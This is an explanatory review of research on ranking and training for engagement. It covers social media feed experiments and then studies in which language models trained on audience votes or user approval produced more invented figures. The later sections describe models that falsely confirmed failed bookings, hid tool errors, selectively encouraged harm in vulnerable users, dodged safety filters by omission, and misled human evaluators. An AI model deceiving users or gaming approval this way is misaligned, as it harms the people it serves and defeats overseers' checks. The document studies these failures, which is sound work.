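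Facebook also tried to penalise harmful posts without changing the reward. When its software judged a post harmful, it could halve the post's score. But scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion, so a post could lose half its score and still reach the top of the feed. The penalty therefore worked on ordinary posts but not on the most engaging ones, which reach the most people. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. Live video made the problem worse, because Facebook weighted it up to 600 times as heavily as other posts until the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and up to 60 times afterwards.

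### What Twitter's ranking added to people's own choices

Angry posts might do well on a platform simply because people choose to follow angry accounts. Studies of YouTube found that many viewers reached extreme videos through subscriptions and links from other sites, although researchers had earlier suspected that recommendations led them there step by step. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) designed an audit of Twitter to separate the algorithm's effect from that of users' choices.

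In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them and hid those tweets from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. They then showed each person both sets mixed in random order and asked what emotions each tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made the reader feel, and whether the reader wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also asked whether the author was hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies, and how the reader now felt about each side.

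The results below compare the engagement-based feed with the chronological one. Differences are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much answers varied within the chronological feed. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 SD small and 0.5 SD medium.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
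| Reader's feelings towards the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Engagement ranking thus added anger and hostility beyond what people had chosen by following accounts. Users were slightly more satisfied with it overall, but they wanted the political tweets it chose less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed, so for politics, more time spent did not mean that users got the tweets they said they wanted. Readers also reported more of every emotion with the engagement-based feed, including happiness and anger. The team had expected it to make them happier and less angry, because happy readers should come back more often.

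The results were similar when the researchers had GPT-4 label the tweets instead of relying on the readers' labels. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and people who rate 20 tweets one by one don't read as they normally would. The comparison may also understate the algorithm's influence, because the algorithm had already affected the chronological feed. By 2023, people writing tweets had had years to learn what it promoted, and users had followed accounts it had shown them.

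The audit by Milli and colleagues is good evidence that engagement ranking promoted divisive political content on Twitter in early 2023. It does not show whether the ranking also promoted falsehoods, because they did not ask anyone whether the tweets were true.

### Why a chronological feed showed more untrustworthy content

The largest experiment to measure both hostility and untrustworthy content took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues assigned some consenting users to a chronological feed for three months and left others with the default algorithm (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). The academics worked with Meta's researchers but had the final say over the paper's text.

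The chronological feed was less engaging. People who had it spent 37% more time on the platforms than the average American monthly user, while those with the algorithmic feed spent 73% more, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*. On Facebook, the chronological feed also had 43% less uncivil content, which agrees with the Twitter audit. But it had 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources, which averaged 2.6% of Facebook feeds. On Instagram, the chronological feed had 22.1% more content from these sources.

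Facebook's algorithm showed people more uncivil content, but less content from untrustworthy sources, than a chronological feed did. The reduction in content from untrustworthy sources suggests that engagement ranking does not always favour falsehood. It is also consistent with some of Meta's internal research, which, according to Stars and Stripes (2023), suggests that the algorithm may show people higher-quality content than a chronological feed does.

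One explanation is that a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook product manager who leaked the internal documents, argued that thousands of users had already joined enormous groups by autumn 2020, and that posts from these groups would have flooded a chronological feed. Another explanation is that Facebook's algorithm also demoted some content that the company considered harmful, so the experiment tested those protections together with engagement ranking.

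*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta introduced 63 temporary emergency changes, known as "break-glass" measures, around the election. Some were designed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so the algorithmic feed changed while the researchers were using it as their baseline, and their paper did not report this. Using a separate dataset of Facebook links, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. They conclude that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of the difference between the feeds.

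A rough calculation suggests that the criticism shrinks the result without reversing it. The chronological feed had 68.8% more untrustworthy content than the algorithmic feed, which means the algorithmic feed had about 41% less than the chronological one. If the emergency measures cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment and left the chronological feed unchanged, the algorithmic feed would still have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content without them. The calculation is only rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the measures covered only part of the experiment.

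Only some details of what the measures did are public. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. Facebook demoted posts in proportion to its software's confidence that they were hateful or incited violence, and demoted publishers with low scores for news quality. It also demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud. It stopped doing this on 30 November, more than three weeks before the experiment finished, and resumed after the attack on the Capitol. Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stand by their process and results, and say they had cautioned that the findings were less simple than Meta suggested. Their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

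Both sides' findings are compatible with the view that engagement ranking favours some misleading content and that a company can offset this by including other factors in its ranking. Nobody ran a version of Facebook's feed with engagement as its only goal, so the experiment cannot show what that feed would have contained.

A companion experiment removed reshared posts from participants' feeds. Resharing was one of the forms of engagement that Facebook rewarded. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, but political news fell by more than half. Participants ended up knowing less about the news, because the change also removed much of the good reporting.

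Exposure also does not always change what people think. The chronological feed had no significant effect on political knowledge or polarisation. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), which uses data from the same election, reports an experiment that cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% over several months and found no measurable effect on numerous outcomes chosen in advance. The average user saw little of this content to begin with, and a small minority saw most of it, so the average results could hide an effect on that minority. Still, exposure alone is weak evidence that a feed has misled people.

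### What later experiments found on X

The 2020 experiments all removed something from the feeds of people who had used Facebook's algorithm for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested the effect of switching an algorithm on. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed, and the experiment moved some of them to the algorithmic one.

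Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by about 0.12 SD. Switching it off had no comparable effect on opinions. Neither change affected polarisation, measured by people's feelings towards the two parties. The researchers found that people who gained the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, whereas those who lost it kept following the same accounts, which probably explains the asymmetry. Earlier experiments that switched an algorithm off may therefore have missed a lasting effect. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways that the survey did not capture, which could explain part of the asymmetry.

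The algorithm also changed where posts came from. News organisations wrote 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The team classified posts by political leaning and type of author but did not check their accuracy. A feed with fewer posts from news organisations and more from activists may well contain more misleading claims, but this is a guess. It is also unclear how much of the change was due to engagement ranking. Posts in the algorithmic feed had several times as many likes, reposts and comments, as one would expect from engagement ranking, but Gauthier and colleagues note that the results also depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

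Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked more closely at which kinds of engagement cause trouble. They asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from accounts each person followed. People's values matched the posts available to them fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But their values had a correlation of −0.15 with those the ranking promoted, so it tended to favour posts at odds with what people said they cared about. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

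Likes and reposts matched people's values well, but replies did so poorly. For Democrats the correlation between replies and values was slightly negative, probably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with a post may therefore receive more posts to argue with, much as Facebook's users did when they pressed the angry face. The engagement data came from just 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say an experiment is still needed to test whether replies cause the mismatch.

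In an experiment, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. Gauthier and colleagues report that this affected how people felt about the opposing party, whereas replacing the whole feed had not. Milli and colleagues report that moving hostile posts down did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts. Engagement was also unchanged after Facebook stopped counting angry reactions. Both results suggest that a platform can remove some of the hostility from a feed with little loss of engagement.

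## What happens when a language model is trained to win an audience?

Feed ranking works with posts that people have already written, but a language model writes its own, so training it on an audience's reactions can change what the posts claim as well as who sees them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured how often two language models wrote misleading or inflammatory messages before and after training them to win over an audience. Most kinds of harmful message became more common, but many of the increases were small, and one model's social media posts contained invented figures less often than before.

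### How the training worked

The two models were Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, both small enough to train on a single graphics processor. They wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from CNN and Daily Mail articles. Every prompt included instructions to be accurate as well as appealing. For social media, the instruction was to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

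The audience consisted of 20 personas, all played by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model. Each persona was defined by a short biography of a film character, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* or an embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each persona read two messages, wrote down its thoughts, and chose the product it would buy, the candidate it would vote for or the post it would like. The personas saw the messages but not the source material, so they could not check the facts.

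El and Zou used these choices in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model wrote two messages from the same source, each preceded by working notes. El and Zou kept the message that most personas chose, together with its notes, as a training example and discarded the other. They did this for 1,024 sources per task, then used supervised fine-tuning to make the model more likely to write messages like the winners. The personas served as the reward model, with the majority's choice as the reward.

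A vote reveals which message won but not why. *Text feedback* therefore adds the personas' written thoughts, which might mention that a pitch was vague or that a detail was appealing. The model learns to write the winning message, as before, and also to predict what each persona wrote about the pair. Training minimises the sum of two penalties:

−log π(winning message | source) − λ × Σᵢ log π(thoughts of persona i | source, both messages)

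Here π is the probability the model assigns to a text, so each penalty shrinks as the winning message or the personas' thoughts become more likely. El and Zou set the weight λ to 1. They hoped a model that could anticipate the audience's comments would also write better messages. In four of the six combinations of model and task, text feedback did improve on the untrained model by more than rejection fine-tuning did.

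The optimisation was light. The audience chose between only two drafts per source, the model trained on each example once, and a training run took an hour or two.

### What changed after training

El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new sources per task. They first had the personas choose between messages from the trained and untrained versions of each model. They report an "excess win rate", the number of percentage points by which the trained version's share of wins exceeds 50%. Qwen's social media posts had an excess win rate of 7.5 after text feedback, which means they beat the untrained model's posts 57.5% of the time, according to *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

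The abstract calls this a "7.5% engagement boost" and describes similar results as increases in sales and vote share. But each persona had to pick one of two messages, so total purchases, votes and likes could not rise. The figures measure how often people would choose one version over the other, and a shop can't use them to forecast extra sales.

A larger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then judged the messages. For "disinformation", it looked for numbers or quantitative claims that were not in the source. The table gives the percentage of messages that it flagged:

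| What the judge looked for | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Unsupported figures in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populist language in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
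| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Unsupported figures in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in social media posts | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The largest relative increase, 188.6%, is in Qwen's social media posts with unsupported figures, which rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. Other percentages in the abstract describe much smaller changes. For example, the "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60% of sales pitches, or about three more in 1,024.

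The examples show how slight the changes in wording can be. In a pitch for a Garmin Fenix 5X smartwatch case, the untrained model did not mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch referred to "high-quality materials", and after text feedback, to "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description did not mention silicone. Another example drew on a news article about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, that killed at least 78 people. The untrained model gave no death toll, the version trained with rejection fine-tuning correctly gave at least 78, and the version trained with text feedback gave 80.

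Populist language is a different kind of harm from false claims, because the phrases the judge looked for, such as "fight for the people", can appear in an accurate statement. El and Zou count such language as misaligned because it oversimplifies issues and divides people. Readers who disagree can ignore those rows without affecting the evidence on false claims.

### How reliable the figures are

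The abstract pairs some gains with harms from different experiments. For sales, it pairs Llama's 6.3-point gain after rejection fine-tuning with the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation after text feedback. This makes little difference, because text feedback produced a similar gain of 5.9 points. The election figures are more misleading. The 4.9-point gain comes from Llama with text feedback, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populism come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. The social media figures all come from one experiment, Qwen with text feedback. El and Zou's abstract on the International Conference on Machine Learning website pairs the numbers in the same way.

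A commenter on Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* complained of "spurious precision" in the figure of 188.6%. The complaint is fair because the starting count was only 17 posts, so a few more or fewer would change the figure a lot. El and Zou's standard deviations come from running the judge three times and don't measure how much a model's output would vary if it were retrained. If we treat the 1,024 messages as independent, the margin of error for a change from a starting rate of 2% is about ±1.2 percentage points. All the changes in sales misrepresentation and unsafe encouragement are smaller than that. Qwen's increases on social media are clearly larger than chance alone would usually produce.

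El and Zou also repeated the experiments with a different simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and urban or rural residence. Sales misrepresentation and populist language rose again for both models and both training methods, so those results are less likely to be due to chance. Unsupported figures in campaign statements did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. El and Zou conclude that the findings on populism and misrepresentation are robust, while the others depend more on the audience.

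The instructions to the untrained models don't mention the audience, so each model should have had about the same rate of posts with unsupported figures in the first experiment and the repeat. Yet the untrained Qwen's rate was 1.66% in the first and 2.70% in the second. Text feedback raised the rate to 4.79% both times, an increase of 189% in the first experiment but only 77% in the second. Rejection fine-tuning raised the rate in the first experiment and lowered it, to 2.38%, in the second. The evidence that training made Qwen's posts less accurate is therefore fairly good for text feedback and weak for rejection fine-tuning.

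Llama's rate of unsupported figures on social media fell in all four comparisons. Posts with invented figures may have won fewer votes than its other posts, which would make Δ negative, but El and Zou don't report how often such posts won. Chance may also explain part of the fall, since the untrained Llama's rate was 7.78% in one experiment and 5.86% in the other.

The judge was a language model, so El and Zou compared its labels with human labels on 20 messages for each of the five harms. They matched on 18 of the 20 messages for each of four harms, and on 16 for unsafe encouragement, where the judge missed some subtle cases. That is reasonable accuracy, but 20 messages are too few to detect a small change in the judge's error rate between trained and untrained models. The judge also checked only numbers when testing for disinformation, so it would have missed a post that blamed the wrong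 group for the Quetta bombing.

### Did the audience's choices cause the increase?

Choosing between two drafts can at most double the share that contain an unsupported figure. If 1.66% of drafts contain one, at most 3.3% of pairs include such a draft, so even if those drafts always won, they would make up no more than 3.3% of the winners that the model learns to imitate. Qwen's rate after rejection fine-tuning was 3.97%. The difference may be due to chance, because a starting rate of 2.70% would put the limit at 5.3%. But fine-tuning may also have made the model less careful with figures, regardless of which drafts the audience chose. El and Zou could have tested this by training another copy of the model on randomly chosen drafts, but they compared only the untrained model and the two methods.

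Other research suggests that such a comparison matters. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning, with no reward for engagement, on text from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, lowered models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Fine-tuning on the same amount of text from Reddit lowered them to a similar extent. El and Zou's models learned from their own writing, so the same effect may not have occurred, but the result shows that fine-tuning can reduce truthfulness even without an engagement reward.

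The audience may also have rewarded detail. A pitch that names a material sounds more helpful than one that doesn't, and a post with a death toll sounds better informed. A model that learns to include more details will make more factual claims, some of them wrong, even if the audience likes true and false details equally. In the Quetta example, both trained models added a death toll, and one got it wrong. El and Zou did not count the total number of figures in the posts, so we can't tell whether Qwen became more likely to get each figure wrong or simply used more of them.

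### What experiments with real people add

El and Zou tested whether people agreed with the simulated shoppers. They recruited 40 online participants, showed each about half of 49 pairs of sales pitches, and excluded two who failed attention checks. The remaining 38 preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the simulated result of 55.9%. This preference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002), though the calculation treats all 925 choices as independent even though each person made many of them.

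The test supports the claim that training on simulated shoppers can produce pitches that real people like better, but it does not show that people prefer misleading ones. At the rate of misrepresentation the judge found in Llama's pitches after text feedback, only about one of the 49 would have misrepresented the product, so nearly all the preference must have come from other qualities. The test also did not check whether participants believed a false claim. It covered only sales, and El and Zou did not use the participants' choices for training. They acknowledge that real users might know enough to penalise invented facts, which would reduce the harm.

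A much larger project used persuasion instead of engagement as the reward and measured accuracy with a real audience. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models that tried to change their minds. They trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

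With Llama models, this procedure moved opinions by an extra 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Both effects were statistically significant. In a second method, similar to rejection fine-tuning, the team trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This increased the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and had no clear effect on persuasion. Many of those conversations probably came from larger and more accurate models, whereas El and Zou's models imitated themselves. Training on an audience's favourites can therefore improve accuracy if the examples come from a more accurate model.

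Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at why accuracy fell. The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims, and choosing replies with the reward model added about one claim per conversation. When the team told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that inaccurate ones increased persuasion. They conclude that the falsehoods were more likely a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it.

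Optimising a model for persuasion can still produce many inaccurate claims as a by-product. The team estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would make 22.1 factual claims per conversation, of which 29.7% would be inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. That is roughly six or seven inaccurate claims instead of one. Reporting only the percentage of inaccurate claims would understate this increase, because the percentage less than doubles.

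### Training on votes and recorded engagement

Reddit users vote each other's comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, used these scores as a reward, hoping to improve how well models judge tone and humour. They trained a reward model on about 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities to predict whether a comment would earn at least 40% of the score of the comment it replied to. It was right 71% of the time. They then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to train six language models, once on ordinary chat conversations and once on Reddit discussions.

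The models became slightly better at recognising humour. But after training on ordinary chat, all six scored lower on TruthfulQA. LLaMA-8B, for instance, fell from −23.0 to −36.2 on a scale where higher is better. This RL training included none of the Reddit text, so Scott and Roberts attribute the decline to the reward itself. They also checked whether the models had lost general knowledge, and found that scores on a test of it fell by no more than one percentage point.

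According to the abstract, factuality fell "across all conditions", but three of the six models scored higher on TruthfulQA after training on Reddit discussions. Two of these, with 70 million and 1 billion parameters, started with quite different scores and finished with nearly identical ones (−5.435 and −5.436). Their outputs may have collapsed into something that the test happens to score well. As in El and Zou's experiments, a model trained in the same way on an unrelated reward would have helped show how much of the decline came from the audience's votes.

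Training on ordinary chat made five of the six models less toxic, but their truthfulness scores fell. By contrast, Facebook's algorithmic feed had more uncivil content than a chronological one but less content from untrustworthy sources. A measure of politeness would not have shown what happened to accuracy in either case.

Simulated audiences are also becoming more realistic. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, built one from the records of a short-video platform. Several of the researchers work for ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Their simulator uses a person's history to predict whether they would like, share, save, dislike or comment on a new video. The team selected 435,000 training samples from 636 million recorded reactions by 2.5 million users. The simulator then scored a separate recommender's suggestions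 during reinforcement learning.

Watching a video changes a real user's state, but researchers can test several alternatives on the simulator from the same starting point. They also avoid the cost and risk of testing poor recommendations on the public. In the experiments, the recommender's reward was the rating from one to five that the simulator predicted the user would give. Li and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean correctly predicting users' reactions and choices, not whether the recommended content was true.

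El and Zou measured some kinds of falsehood but used film characters as their audience. Li and colleagues modelled real users' behaviour but tested only how accurately their model predicted it. Neither study measured falsehood in content optimised for a simulated audience based on real behaviour. Such a simulator should be better at identifying what attracts people, including any misleading content that does.

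### Why companies might do it anyway

El and Zou took their title from Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, as Language Log explains. Alexander used Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice, as a name for situations where competition pushes everyone towards a result nobody wants. Suppose two newspapers are in such a situation, and 1,000 readers each choose one newspaper's post about the same story. The number of readers is illustrative, but the table uses the win rate and the rates of unsupported figures from Qwen's first social media experiment with text feedback. It assumes that readers are as likely to choose a post with an unsupported figure as any other post by the same model.

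| | Readers of newspaper A | Readers of newspaper B | Readers who see an unsupported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trains its model | 500 | 500 | 17 |
| Only A trains | 575 | 425 | 35 |
| Both train | 500 | 500 | 48 |

Each newspaper gains 75 readers by training, whatever the other does. Once both have trained, they have as many readers as before, but almost three times as many people have seen an unsupported figure. Neither newspaper can stop on its own without losing readers. El and Zou argue that the public usually bears the cost of such harms and that companies pay only if a court finds them liable, a situation economists call a market failure.

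The argument is plausible, but El and Zou did not test this kind of competition. Each model learned from pairs of its own drafts and then competed against its untrained version or the version trained by the other method, never against a rival that was also adapting. A newspaper with no competitors would get the same model if it trained on the same choices. Competition gives companies a reason to train on audience reactions, but the misleading content comes from the reward. The table also leaves out readers who discover an error and stop trusting the newspaper. Losing their trust could make training a bad investment.

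Some outside limits already exist. American law prohibits deceptive commercial practices, so a seller who invents a silicone case takes a legal risk. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task as unsafe but allowed the sales and social media tasks, which means it restricted a sensitive topic rather than the practice of training a model to win an audience.

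If people leave their shopping to AI assistants, sales agents will have to persuade other language models, and a simulated audience will closely resemble the real one. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined emails between language models in a competitive market. Its classifier labelled 12.6% of the 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims, although the researchers had not set up the market to provoke them. Models were more likely to send such emails when they were short of stock and after they had received one. The rate declined over time, and more capable models were no less likely to mislead. These results do not establish that training models on market outcomes would make them mislead more often.

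## What happens when the reward is the user's approval?

A thumbs-up may be a better reward than a click because users give it after reading and can withhold it if they feel cheated. But they can penalise only the errors they notice, so they may approve an answer that has misled them. In experiments that trained language models on approval, the models became better at pleasing people without becoming more accurate, and some began to hide or invent facts.

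### Why people approve of answers that mislead them

Suppose the newspaper adds a chatbot that answers readers' questions, and its reward is the share of answers that get a thumbs-up. A reader asks whether her tap water is safe, but the utility did not test her street. Say, for illustration, that 40% of readers in her position give a thumbs-up to the honest answer that nobody knows yet. A false assurance that the water is safe gets a thumbs-up from 90% of those who believe it and none of those who see through it. If a fraction q of readers see through the assurance, its approval rate is 0.9 × (1 − q), which is higher than the honest answer's unless at least 56% of readers see through it. Readers can't see or taste lead in water, so q will probably be close to zero.

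*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why people reward answers that are bad for them. People like answers that support what they already believe. They rate an answer immediately, although its harm may appear much later. They can't see everything a chatbot does, especially when it operates other software for them. A few may reward bad answers deliberately, to corrupt the training.

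Paid raters share some of these weaknesses, but a model usually has no information about who will rate an answer, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, which lets a model learn what works on each kind of user.

### What a model learned from simulated thumbs-up

User ratings are free and arrive continuously, so companies are tempted to train on them. Williams and colleagues simulated users to study the effects of this training without exposing real people to them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In most settings, another copy of the same model played the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model to make thumbs-up replies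 more likely and thumbs-down replies less likely. The updated model held new conversations, and the researchers repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

They did this in four settings:

| Setting | What the user brings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | A strong urge to do something harmful, such as gamble | To encourage it |
| Booking | A request for a flight, room, table or ticket, which a faulty tool can't fulfil | To hide the failure |
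| Advice | Doubts about whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's own opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had rarely shown them outside the advice setting. Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

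The booking setting is the clearest case of a user who can't judge what she is rating. In one conversation, a user asks for three tickets to *Hamilton* and gives the theatre and date. The chatbot sends a request to a ticketing tool, which returns an error because its database connection has failed. The user sees only the chatbot's next message, not the request or the error.

An honest chatbot would report the error, but the simulated users tended to give low ratings to messages that mentioned one. The model learned three ways to avoid these low ratings. It told users that the booking had succeeded, and they rated it well because they could not tell a false confirmation from a real one. It cast doubt on the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It also carried on as if nothing had gone wrong and asked for more information, which required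 no false statement but left the user believing that the booking was still under way. The user would discover the failure only at the theatre, long after her rating had been used in training.

The tool failed every time, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. A more reliable tool would give the model fewer chances to lie, but it would not remove the incentive, because users would still give low ratings to honest reports of the remaining failures.

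### How training can single out 2% of users

In the therapy setting, users are unlikely to all reward encouragement to gamble or steal, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only a minority did and most rewarded sensible advice. The model saw a short profile of each user, and the vulnerable minority's profiles implied that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

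Suppose that encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 5 (illustrative numbers again). Encouraging everybody would change the average rating by −4.84, so training would eliminate the behaviour. Encouraging only the vulnerable 2% would change it by +0.06, and training can reinforce that behaviour if anything in the conversation distinguishes the two groups. The exponential formula for a trained policy adjusts probabilities separately for each prompt, so the size of the vulnerable group affects how quickly the behaviour emerges more than how extreme it can become.

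A model can learn to identify vulnerable users by a trait unrelated to their vulnerability. In follow-up experiments where half the users were vulnerable, Williams and colleagues gave vulnerable users a preference for red and the others a preference for blue, and the model learned to use the colour to tell the groups apart. When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to infer the type of user from the rest of the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others, so misidentifying users put more people at risk.

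Standard safety tests often missed this behaviour. The researchers used a test of toxic language and two tests of sycophancy, one of which checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one. Many of the trained models scored about the same as the original. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference from the original, probably because the test questions contained none of the signs that triggered the behaviour. Averages can also hide targeted harm, since a chatbot that misled every user in that vulnerable 2% and nobody else would still behave well in 98% of conversations.

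### When safeguards made the behaviour harder to see

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. They first mixed ordinary safety-training examples into each round. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking.

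The second safeguard used GPT-4o mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training, whatever rating the user had given. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking. The judge often failed to recognise this as a problem, even though the researchers had shown it the tool's error message and told it explicitly that hiding errors from the user was deceptive. The filter caught only one form of deception, so the model learned another, as can happen when readers punish false statements but not omissions.

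The team also asked a model trained in the therapy setting to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful encouragement as being for the user's good. Williams and colleagues point out that such reasoning may not match the process that produces the reply, so it is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate. The result does suggest that a company could not rely on a model's written reasoning to find out what the model had learned from training on user approval.

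### Would real people reward these answers?

The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers' prompts determined what the simulated users liked. In the advice setting, for example, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and could then give higher ratings. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show what training on approval can produce, not how often this happens. They add that only a small minority of real users would need to give such ratings, since 2% of users was enough.

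That reply is convincing for the therapy setting, the only one tested with a small minority of users. The booking setting doesn't need that reply, because no user can see the tool's error. It is still unknown how often real users reward harmful answers, and whether their ratings are consistent enough for a model to learn from.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) found a similar problem with simulated customers who were polite rather than demanding. Very small language models worked by day and trained each night on the attempts that a separate model, reading users' reactions, judged the users to have approved of. This approval was a useful signal only when users knew what had happened. In a customer-service test, customers saw the conversation but not the company's database. The separate model read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected for training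 were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. In a shopping test, users knew whether they had received the right product. For two weeks, the best version of the system kept four of five agents performing close to agents trained on true outcomes, but the benefit later faded.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues published evidence from real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), two months before the study by Williams and colleagues. They tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which normally uses a reward model trained on people's ratings. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The reward model had learned either from people's judgements of such arguments or from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. In the other task, a model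 wrote programs. The team had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. A pilot study had shown that people check programs in much the same way.

The researchers then paid 45 people to judge whether the models' answers were correct, with bonuses for being right. They allowed three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The table gives changes in percentage points and the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct:

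| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

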